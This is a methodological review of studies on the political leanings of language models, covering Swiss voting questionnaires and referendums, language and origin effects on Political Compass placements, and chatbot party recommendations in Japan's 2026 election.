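Models sided mostly with left-wing parties in both questionnaire and parliamentary tests, but each study used different models and only one kind of question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (June 2026), Joel Barmettler gave one set of models both a Swiss voting questionnaire and the proposals from 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centrist parties on the referendums.

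### Swiss parties and referendums

Switzerland's six main parties are, from left to right, the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals (GLP), the Centre, the Liberals (FDP) and the Swiss People's Party (SVP). The SVP is the largest, with 27.9% of the vote in 2023.

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year. Constitutional changes approved by parliament always go to a vote (a mandatory referendum). Ordinary laws do so only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days (an optional referendum), as Swissinfo explains. Citizens can also propose a constitutional amendment, called a popular initiative, by collecting 100,000 signatures. According to the Federal Statistical Office (FSO, 2024), voters have accepted 75% of the mandatory referendums since 1848, 58% of the optional ones and only 11% of the initiatives. Before each vote, the government sends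 out a booklet explaining the proposals, and the parties recommend Yes or No or leave the choice to their supporters.

### The questionnaire result

The 2023 edition of Smartvote, the main Swiss voting advice application, has 75 questions. Barmettler dropped eight that ask for budget allocations and used the other 67. He queried 72 models and excluded six, mainly for refusing more than a quarter of the questions. He compared the remaining 66 with 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger house of parliament.

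The models answered in German, on a scale of no (0), rather no (25), rather yes (75) and yes (100). The agreement formula was:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

Identical answers score 100%, and a "yes" against a "no" scores 0%. Squaring the difference between answers reduces the penalty for mild disagreement, so "rather yes" against "rather no" still scores 75%.

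Agreement was generally highest with the SP and the Greens and lowest with the SVP. Barmettler also made a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis of the members' answers alone and projected the models onto it. All 66 models fell in a narrow cluster to the left of the average member. But the parties nearest the middle of the cluster were the Green Liberals and the Centre, and many models agreed most with the Green Liberals. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) had found a similar pattern using a 30-question version of Smartvote. Seven of the twelve candidates who best matched ChatGPT came from the Green Liberals or their youth wing.

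"Centre-left" describes the questionnaire result better than "left", because average agreement with the SP was only four percentage points higher than with the Centre among the eight models that Barmettler later compared on both tests.

### The referendum result

For the second test, Barmettler took the federal votes from March 2021 to March 2026, leaving out two ballot questions on which Yes and No did not mean support and opposition. He gave nine flagship models the official text in German, French, Italian and Romansh and required them to answer Yes or No. He used three levels of detail: the summary, the summary with factual background, and the whole booklet with the arguments for and against. His main analysis uses the German summaries and eight models, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of them. Agreement is the percentage of votes on which a model's answer matched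 a party's official recommendation, excluding votes on which the party made none.

To compare the two tests, he ranked the parties from left to right and correlated that ranking with each model's agreement scores. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. The positive average does not mean that the models sided with the right. A model that agreed most with the Centre, followed by the FDP, the Green Liberals, the SP, the Greens and the SVP, would have a correlation of 0.03. If the SVP were fourth instead of last, the correlation would be 0.54. On the referendums, five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre, and the models' average agreement was 22 points higher with the Centre than with the SP. Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests.

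The correlation rose for all eight models, so the test for this shift gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with eight models. The test does not show whether the shift would occur with another set of proposals, because all eight models voted on the same 48.

Questionnaire answers also did not predict which models would vote further left. The correlation between a model's position on the Smartvote map and its leaning in the referendums was −0.25 (p = 0.55). However, eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, and they were so close together on the map that there was little variation to predict from.

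### Languages and refusals

The table shows how often each model voted Yes in German, how often its German answer matched the real result, and how often it gave the same answer in all four languages:

| Model | Yes votes (%) | Match with result (%) | Same answer in four languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
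| Command A | 50 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 70.8 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 69.6 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 60.4 | 83.3 |

Llama answered Yes to 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral answered Yes to 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it refused 42% of the Romansh prompts, and counting those refusals as No would lower the figure to about 48%. Only these two models showed statistically significant differences between languages. The differences did not match the voting divide between German- and French-speaking Switzerland, so the models were not reproducing how each region votes.

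Grok's answers were consistent partly because it rarely voted Yes, doing so on 6% to 17% of proposals depending on the language. If its Yes votes in each language had been spread across the proposals at random, it would still have given the same answer in all four languages about 61% of the time. A model that votes Yes half the time would do so only 12.5% of the time, so GPT-5.4's consistency is much more impressive than Grok's.

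Refusals depended on the amount of text as well as the language. Gemini refused 98% of the German summaries but only 13% of the German prompts that contained the whole booklet. Grok refused longer prompts more often, rejecting 22–27% of those in German and 50–73% of those in French, but fewer than 9% in the other conditions. A placement based on only one version of the prompt can therefore leave out a model that would have answered another version.

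### Principles and decisions

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote questions are about principles, while referendums are about specific bills with costs. A model may agree with a progressive principle and still reject a bill based on it. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more bills will agree with them less, even if it has not moved to the right.

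The two tests differ less than this suggests. Smartvote includes statements of principle, such as the claim that everyone benefits from a free market in the long run, but *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) describes them as one type of question alongside policy questions, such as whether to raise the retirement age. One question in the 2023 edition proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is as concrete as many ballot proposals. Barmettler's Smartvote prompts also contained arguments for and against, which the referendum summaries lacked.

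More detail made little difference to the votes. Across the three levels of information, the models gave the same answer on 81% to 96% of proposals. The main exception was Grok, whose share of Yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the whole booklet, though this reflects only seven changed votes among the 36 it answered. If models turned against progressive bills because they saw the trade-offs, the full arguments should have had a larger effect, unless the summary had already revealed those trade-offs.

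Barmettler predicts that concrete proposals will move models rightward in any country. Models tested on parliamentary motions in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, which were also concrete, still agreed most with the left. Those models were older and smaller and did not answer a matching questionnaire, so these results don't settle the prediction. It has no support yet outside Switzerland.

### Four answers and two

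The scoring also changed between the tests. Barmettler argues that reducing four answer options to two lowers agreement but cannot reverse its direction. He concedes, however, that he cannot fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour.

His argument is too strong. Suppose a model and two parties answer ten questions. The model answers "rather yes" to four questions where party A answers "rather no", and "yes" to two where party B answers "no". All other answers are identical. On the Smartvote formula, the model agrees 90% with party A and 80% with party B. If the only options are "yes" and "no", the figures are 60% and 80%, so the closest party changes from A to B even though no opinion has changed.

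The Smartvote formula favours parties whose members give mild answers, which Barmettler says is typical of the centrist parties. A model that chose among the four answers at random would score 78% with a party that always answered mildly and 59% with one that always answered firmly. In the referendums, it would score 50% with both. Removing this advantage should have hurt the Centre, yet the Centre ranked first, so the formula alone probably did not cause the shift.

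A model may also answer differently when it has only two options. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values. The models supported 74.5% of the judgments on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. A similar drop in the Swiss test would have reduced agreement with the left-wing parties the most.

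### Voting No

Two of the eight models, Grok and Mistral, voted No on 94% and 83% of the proposals, respectively. Of the 23 proposals Barmettler classified as progressive, Grok rejected 91% and Mistral 78%. Of the 17 he classified as conservative, Grok rejected 94% and Mistral 88%. He concludes that these two models are averse to change rather than left- or right-wing.

A general aversion to change cannot explain the whole shift, because the other six models also shifted towards the centre, even though they voted Yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals. They may still have been more reluctant to accept change than a left-wing voter would be. Checking this requires comparing each model's share of Yes votes with each party's. GLP's *Parolenspiegel Grünliberale Partei Schweiz* (2026), the Green Liberals' list of their recommendations, contains 28 for Yes and 18 for No over the same 48 votes, so a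 program that always voted No would agree with 39% of these recommendations.

Grok and Mistral voted No on most proposals, but their votes still depended on content. Swiss voters accepted 22 of the 48 proposals and rejected 26, so always voting No would match the result 54% of the time. Grok's 60.4% is three matches more than that, and Mistral's 70.8% is eight more. Grok voted Yes three times and Mistral eight times, so every proposal they supported passed. If Mistral had chosen its eight at random, the chance that all of them would pass is less than one in a thousand. It may have identified proposals with broad support, or its training data may have included the results.

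A model that tends to vote No may prefer existing policy or just the word "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found both preferences in moral dilemmas. Models favoured inaction more than people did, and most also leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that chatbot training caused both tendencies. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German, the language of Barmettler's main analysis, so the English result may not apply to that analysis.

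Three of the Swiss votes could help to distinguish a tendency to preserve current policy from a tendency to answer "no". They concerned the Covid-19 Act, which parliament had already put into force, so a Yes vote kept existing rules. A model with the first tendency should vote Yes on these, while one with the second should still vote No.

### Remembering the results

GPT-5.4 matched the real result on 47 of the 48 votes. Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious objection to drawing conclusions from such matches, since the models' training data probably included news about the votes. His prompts also contained each vote's title and date, which makes the result easier to recall.

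The models' accuracy on close votes is especially suspicious. In 13 of the 48 votes, the winning side got no more than 55%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched the result in 12 of those. Someone guessing at random would do that well less than once in 500 attempts. The two models were also the most consistent across languages, as one would expect if they remembered the results. Barmettler cites the inconsistency of Mistral and Llama as evidence against memorisation, but that is little evidence about whether GPT-5.4 and Claude memorised the results.

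He also compared votes held before and after each model's release. Only Command A and Llama had as many as eight later votes. Command A matched the results of 80% of the earlier votes and 75% of the later ones, while Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is statistically significant, but with so few votes, even a fall to 50% for Command A would not have been significant. The comparison provides no evidence about the two models most likely to have remembered the results.

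If a model repeats referendum results from memory, those results determine how often it agrees with each party, because each party has its own record of being on the winning side. Barmettler disagrees, arguing that even perfect memory could not explain the shift to the centre, because knowing the result does not determine which party a model agrees with. Wagschal's *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz und die Wirkung auf die Staatstätigkeit*, which studied Swiss referendums from 1848 to 2022, found that centrist parties' recommendations won especially often and those of parties at the edges clearly less often. The Green Liberals were on the winning side in 33 of the 46 votes on which they made a recommendation. A program that repeated every result would therefore agree with them 72% of the time, and would probably look centrist without having any political leaning.

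DeepSeek is the best evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. It matched only 70% of the results but agreed with 88% of the Centre's recommendations and 89% of the government's, which is more than remembered results can produce. Barmettler takes the similarity of the last two figures as a sign of centrism rather than deference to the government, but either could produce similar figures when the Centre and the government mostly recommend the same thing. The government also writes the summaries that the models read, so its wording may have influenced their answers.

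The overall match with voters is less impressive than it looks for most of the other models. Of the 48 proposals, voters rejected 17 of the 21 popular initiatives and accepted 18 of the 27 proposals from parliament. Someone who opposed every initiative and supported everything else, without reading the booklet, would match 73% of the results.

### A cleaner test

The Swiss study shows that the party closest to a model can change with the test, but it changed the proposals, the number of answers, the supporting text and the source of the parties' positions all at once. A cleaner test would present each proposal both as a short Smartvote-style question and as a booklet summary, and would try each of these with two answers and with four. It would compare every version with the official party recommendations to keep the benchmark constant. If agreement with the left fell only when the summary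 replaced the short question, that would support Barmettler's explanation. If it fell whenever two answers replaced four, the number of answers would be the more likely cause.

Adding a negated version of each question, as Ceron and colleagues did, would help with the preference for No but would not be enough. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) notes that in an ordinary yes/no question, the verdict, the answer word and its place in the list of options all change together. He varied them separately in an experiment on ten frontier models. Several of the newest models showed almost no bias when he only reversed the question, yet still favoured one verdict. Results were close to those from a graded scale when models explained their decision in free text and another model recorded it as support or opposition. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the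 cases that both had scored.

Ruling out memory of the results requires newer votes. Barmettler's comparison would gain some if it counted votes from the end of each model's training data instead of from its release, which often comes months later. In June 2026, after all the tested models had come out, Swiss voters accepted a change to the civilian service law and rejected an initiative to keep the population below ten million. Two votes are too few for a test, and at the recent rate of about ten a year, a useful sample would take several years to collect. Cantonal referendums could supply more. Researchers could also record the models' answers after each booklet is published but before the vote, so that there is no result to remember.

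## Whether language or country of origin changes a model's placement

A Mexican who asks a chatbot about taxes in Spanish may get a different answer from an American who asks in English. At least four things could cause the difference, and studies often change more than one of them at once:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Language of the question | The same statement about the top tax rate in English and in Spanish |
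| Country named in the question | "Mexico should raise its top tax rate" and "Spain should raise its top tax rate" |
| National identity assigned to the model | "Answer as a Mexican citizen" and "Answer as a Spanish citizen" |
| Country of origin | A model from an American company and a model from a Chinese one |

Language and country are easy to confuse because the language of a question can imply a country when the question names none. "The top tax rate should rise" may suggest the United States in English, and Spain or Mexico in Spanish. Researchers can test for this by naming the same country in both languages. If the answers differed before and now agree, the implied country caused the difference.

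### The Political Compass in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. They sent each statement separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and ran the whole test four times. The main test assigned no identity to the models. The average economic and social scores were:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
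|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

Fourteen of the 15 placements (five models in three languages) are on the libertarian left, and the exception, GPT-3.5 in French, is near the centre. The order of the models varies much more between languages. On each axis, four of the ten pairs of models are in a different order in Spanish than in English. In French, four pairs differ from English on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking is almost useless for predicting the other two.

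Some of these reversals mean little, because the three OpenAI models are within 0.07 points of each other on the English economic axis and another English run could reorder them. The four economic reversals in Spanish are more convincing, because they all involve Mistral Large, which moves from furthest right of the five models in English to furthest left in Spanish.

### What survives each check

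Random variation between runs does not explain the larger shifts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also recalculated every difference 10,000 times with randomly drawn sets of statements, to check whether a few statements accounted for the shifts. The 90% interval excluded zero for 13 of the 30 differences between languages.

They then had DeepL, a translation program, produce new Spanish and French versions from the English. For a separate check, they reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score was from its English one, with positive numbers meaning further right:

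| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, retranslated | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, retranslated | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 | +0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
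| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 |

Twelve of the 13 differences remained after retranslation, so faults in the official translations cannot explain most of them. Three economic and three social reversals appeared in both Spanish versions, and three economic and four social reversals appeared in both French versions. The shifts under the two translations correlated at 0.94 or higher, but GPT-3.5's very large shifts inflate those correlations. Without GPT-3.5, the economic correlations are about 0.8 for Spanish and 0.85 for French.

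Rewording the statements changed the results more. GPT-3.5 no longer moved right in Spanish, and the other four models were now at least a point further left in Spanish than in English. Much of this is probably due to changes in the English scores. Rewording the English statements moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, while the average difference between the official English and Spanish versions was only 0.8 points. Translating into German and back can also change a statement's meaning, so not all of that movement reflects sensitivity to style.

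Scores also differed between languages on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but the pattern changed. Mistral Large was again further left in Spanish. GPT-3.5 did not repeat its rightward shift, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen, which had barely moved on the official Political Compass, shifted left. The evidence that scores depend on language is therefore stronger than the evidence that Spanish moves any given model in a particular direction.

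### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance across languages if it is free of differential item functioning between them. Psychologists usually test for this with a model of each answer:

answer to statement i = τᵢ + λᵢ × position + error

Here τᵢ is how readily respondents agree with the statement, and λᵢ is how much their agreement depends on their position. Both need to be equal across languages. If the French version of a statement about punishing criminals sounds harsher than the English one, people with the same views will agree with it less, and τᵢ will be lower in French.

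Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not run this test, and five models would be too few for it. Their results show that the scores are not comparable, but not exactly why. A bilingual person presumably has one opinion on abortion, so if they answer the two versions differently, the translation is probably the cause. A language model, however, might recommend different policies in French and English. French and English speakers would then receive different advice even if the questionnaire were perfectly translated, and they would have no easy way of noticing. Comparing longer answers in both languages could help distinguish these explanations. If a model recommends the same abortion law in both, the gap in its scores probably comes from the questionnaire.

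### Assigned nationalities

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, tested whether a model's assigned nationality matters as much as the language. They gave 15 models the questionnaire in English with an opening such as "As a French citizen", for each of the 50 most populous countries. They also gave it in those countries' 33 official languages without a nationality, and then combined the two. For each model they found the average position within each set of tests and measured how far the individual results were from it:

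distance = √((economic score − average economic score)² + (social score − average social score)²)

The mean distance was 1.24 points when only the nationality changed, 3.15 when only the language changed, and 3.00 when both did. In paired tests, changing only the language produced a significant shift in 19 of 30 comparisons, and changing only the nationality did so in 11 of 30.

The gap between 1.24 and 3.15 probably exaggerates the political effect of language. Helwe and colleagues used Google Translate, and each model completed the test in only 14 to 28 of the 33 languages. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to everything, which suggests a translation fault. The nationality tests were all in English, so translation problems could not affect them. The study also does not compare the imitation citizens with real ones, so it cannot show whether a model imitates a Nigerian voter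 accurately.

The effect of language can also depend on the identity a model is asked to adopt. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had models answer as supporters of five Argentine political camps, including Peronists and libertarians. Qwen's answers showed no clear shifts between languages without an identity, but did under four of the five identities. Mistral Large showed clear shifts without an identity, but these disappeared when it was given one. Researchers therefore cannot measure the effect of Spanish once and subtract it from the answers a model gives as an Argentine voter.

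### Why other studies found smaller differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found that language had very little effect on models' answers. They used the 239 voting advice statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Overall left–right positions did not differ significantly between English and the other languages. The few exceptions included stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

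The disagreement with Levy Yeyati and colleagues is more likely to come from the instrument and the scoring than from the choice of languages or models. Weeber and colleagues recorded only agreement or disagreement and averaged over several wordings. On the Political Compass, a model can change its score by moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" without changing sides on any issue. The choice of languages cannot explain the disagreement, because Weeber and colleagues' five languages include all three that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used. Both studies also tested GPT-3.5, the model that moved furthest on the Political Compass.

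Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. On the official Political Compass, the five models' economic scores averaged only 0.05 points further right in Spanish than in English, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large moved in opposite directions. Looking for a single effect of Spanish on all models would also have missed these shifts. Weeber and colleagues did test each model separately, and found significant differences for three, including GPT-3.5, on the environment and the welfare state. But they had kept only the six of their original 15 models that passed at least half of the tests for consistent answers. This filter makes sense for finding stable positions, but it also removes the models most likely to change with the language.

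Results vary more across less closely related languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the official Political Compass test in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of the instruction. Answers in English were consistently among the most left-wing and libertarian. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often stayed nearer the centre or further right as models grew larger. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that answers were most stable in English and more variable in the Pakistani languages. Models were trained on less text in many of these languages, so poorer comprehension could produce some of the differences.

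The effect of model size depends on the measure used. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, larger models' placements were mostly closer together across languages. But the number of language pairs that differed significantly on the social axis rose from 28 of 91 in the smaller Aya model to 53 in the larger one. Both can be true if the larger model also varies less between phrasings, because small gaps are then easier to distinguish from noise. The number of significant pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much language matters.

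Helwe and colleagues found the opposite pattern in distances, with smaller models usually more stable. Their smallest Gemma model averaged close to the centre across languages. As on the Wahl-O-Mat, erratic answers may keep a small model near the centre, here in every language, while a larger one answers firmly only in the languages it handles well. If so, the small model's stability doesn't indicate a settled ideology.

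### Reducing the differences

Some of a model's political leaning seems to be shared across languages. Weeber and colleagues trained two models towards the left or right using only English party manifestos, and the models' answers shifted almost equally in all five languages tested. Gurgurov and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction derived from English examples, and its answers also moved in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But one setting raised the average number of unusable Turkish answers from 0.6 to 32.8.

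Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, propose a way of using such directions to bring languages closer together, called Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering. They record a model's activations for opposing political statements in each language, then rotate them mathematically to line up with the English ones. Averaging the difference between neutral and biased activations over all languages gives a single direction. While the model writes, the method moves its activations towards neutral, with a strength that depends on the model's confidence:

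strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

Uncertainty is near 0 when the model strongly favours one next token and near 1 when many are about equally likely. (The paper's final formula has the sign reversed, and would push answers away from neutral.)

Steering reduced the range of average scores across 32 languages from 5.1 points to 1.7. Before steering, the scores ran from −2.49 in Portuguese to +2.62 in Zulu; afterwards, they ran from −0.78 to +0.90. There was little loss of quality on automatic measures of fluency and coherence.

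This is a large reduction, but the languages kept almost the same order. Every language's score shrank by a similar proportion, to between 31% and 44% of its original size. Replacing strong answers with mild ones could have a similar effect without making the model's policies more alike across languages.

It is also unclear how well the scores measure ideology. Nadeem and colleagues interpret positive scores as right-wing or authoritarian, but their formula gives positive points for agreement and shows no step that reverses them for left-wing statements. If there is no such step, the high scores in Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga may partly reflect a tendency to agree in languages the models know poorly. They tested the method only on models with about 7 billion parameters, and acknowledge that using English as the reference may carry over the political slant of the models' English answers. Even if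 the method worked perfectly, it would make answers more uniform around the Political Compass's zero, which is not the centre of any country's party system.

### Models from different countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, make the broadest case that origin matters. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then gave each model its own descriptions in new conversations and asked it to rate how positive the writer seemed about the person. They averaged the ratings for figures associated with causes such as equality or nationalisation to build a profile of each model in each language.

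Models from Western countries were relatively favourable towards figures associated with equality, minorities and human rights, and Russian models towards critics of the West. The method has the advantage of not asking models for their opinions. But language and origin overlap, and the main dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, also separated answers in Western languages from answers in other languages. The study's most striking contrast is between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English, and that comparison cannot show whether language or origin matters.

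The title also claims more than the evidence supports, because nobody measured the creators' ideology. Models from the same country also differed from each other, including the American ones on progressive values. The Arab group, which stood out most, contained only two models. A model can also have more than one country of origin. Saudi Arabia's Silma is a further-trained version of a Google model, and Russia's Vikhr is a further-trained version of a model from the French company Mistral.

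Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separate language from origin. They had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and stories about 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China, with the same 36,000 prompts for every model, half in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had checked against 500 human-labelled responses, classified the texts from wholly favourable to wholly critical of the issue. The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones:

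| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On China issues, all four models wrote more favourably in Chinese. On US issues, Chinese prompts made the American models more favourable and the Chinese models more critical, so the effect of language depended on the model's origin. The average effect of language, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was slightly larger than that of origin (0.066 against 0.056). A text that was favourable on an issue was not always favourable to the country, since one of the US issues was closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States.

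Two models per country are also too few to separate a country's influence from a company's. On China issues in Chinese, the two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, differ by 24 points, which is as large as the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Lim and Röttger therefore call their claims about origin descriptive, not causal.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, get closer to identifying a cause by comparing seven base models with the chat versions the same companies made from them. The models read about incidents such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Each pair appeared in both orders so that position in the text could not decide the result. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral towards China as a base model, but its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

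Six of the seven models moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent expected from the maker's country, which for the three Western models meant away from China. If a coin flip decided each model's direction, six or more would match the expectation, or six or more would go against it, about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The results for Mistral are weak because it seldom chose either answer in English. The comparison suggests that training after the base model can create a national preference, but it doesn't show that the company intended one. In Kamal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on political text moved Political Compass scores no differently than fine-tuning on neutral text.

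Barmettler, by contrast, found that origin did not predict where models fell on the Swiss voting questionnaire. These results are compatible because a Chinese and an American model may disagree about Taiwan and still give the same answer on Swiss pensions. A model's preference for one country over another also does not show where it falls among a country's parties. In addition, the models fell close together on that questionnaire, so there was little variation for origin to explain.

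A better test of origin would have teams in several countries each train the same base model into a chatbot. Vikhr and the Mistral model it was built on already allow a small version of this comparison. Giving both the same national questionnaires, in Russian and in French, would show whether the additional training changed the model's placement among parties or only its views of Russia and the West.

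## Which parties chatbots recommend to voters

Recommending a party is a different task from giving an opinion, such as that taxes should rise. To recommend a party, a model has to combine a voter's views with information about the parties and use some rule to decide which match is best. A model whose own answers are closest to the Greens can still be right to recommend the AfD to a voter who wants much less immigration and cares about little else.

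A large share of recommendations for one party does not by itself show that a chatbot is skewed, because many of the voters may agree with that party. Researchers need to compare the recommendations with a benchmark that gives the best match for the same voters. If the two differ, the chatbot may have wrong information about the parties or may match voters to them in a questionable way. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) quotes the political economist Andrew Hall, who calls these the informational problem and the advisory problem.

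### Japan, February 2026

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models in the week before Japan's Lower House election of 8 February. They asked each model to search the web and choose one of eleven parties for the proportional ballot, on which people vote for a party instead of a candidate. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched posts on X.

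The study's 36,300 synthetic voters are really 1,100 profiles, which the researchers submitted again every day, on seven days for most models. Each profile gave a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. Most also stated one opinion on one of 12 issues and called that issue the voter's most important. One profile in 25 stated no opinion. These profiles form the control condition, which shows whom a model recommends by default:

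effect of an opinion = party's share with the opinion − party's share in the control condition

In the control condition, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41% to 50% of the time. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to name a party more than half the time. The models rarely named the Japanese Communist Party (JCP), with none doing so more than 7.3% of the time.

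Adding a left-leaning opinion often changed this completely. The table shows how many percentage points the JCP's share changed on six of the 12 issues, for the version of Grok that searched only the web. The last column shows how many other parties gave the same answer as the JCP on that issue in a newspaper's questionnaire.

| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | Other parties with the JCP's answer |
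|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | 6 |
| Keep Article 9 | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | 2 |
| Move away from nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 | 3 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | +9 | +48 | +44 | +28 | 5 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 5 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 | 2 |

The JCP, the small Social Democratic Party and the left-wing populist party Reiwa all oppose changing the constitution, so any of them would be a reasonable recommendation for a voter who wants to keep Article 9. A model that chose among them at random would name the JCP a third of the time, but Grok named it about 99% of the time. Grok was just as one-sided on corporate donations, although seven of the eleven parties wanted to ban them, including the right-wing Sanseito.

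The last two rows show that left-leaning opinions did not always lead the models to recommend the JCP. When the voter wanted more foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini's recommendations for the LDP rose by 72 points, even though the LDP had told the newspaper that it favoured neither more nor fewer. Averaged over all 12 issues, a left-leaning opinion raised the JCP's share of recommendations by 29 to 60 points, depending on the model.

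The design probably exaggerates the tilt toward the JCP that a real voter would see. A profile with a single opinion nearly always leaves several parties tied, while a voter who mentions four or five issues gives the model more information to separate them. The study clearly shows that the models broke ties in the JCP's favour, but not how often they would recommend the wrong party to a left-wing voter who gave a full set of views.

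### Did open websites cause the pattern?

Miyazaki and Hall trace the preference for the JCP to which sites the models can access. The party's website is free and open, and includes its daily newspaper, Akahata, which looks like any other news site, but Japan's main newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies' programs. The JCP's site was among the three most cited for GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. In a separate test, models asked to label 30 web addresses as news media or public relations often labelled Akahata as news. The researchers concede that this label is not clearly wrong, since Akahata publishes news articles and signed editorials.

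All of this fits the explanation, but other results in the same paper count against it. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, especially the business daily Nikkei. If reading party websites caused the skew, GPT-5 Mini should have shown the stronger skew, but Grok's was stronger on Article 9, nuclear power and corporate donations. Grok's many newspaper links also suggest that the barriers did not keep it from reading newspapers.

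Before the election, the researchers changed a model's sources while holding the model constant only once, when they added X to Grok's search. This lowered the JCP's share of recommendations by one percentage point and the LDP's by 1.4, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. Such small changes don't suggest that Grok's recommendations depended heavily on what it found.

The most direct evidence comes from reruns in March 2026, in which the researchers switched off web search. The table shows how much a left-leaning opinion raised the JCP's share in three newer models, averaged over the issues:

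| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 | +60 |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 | +42 |

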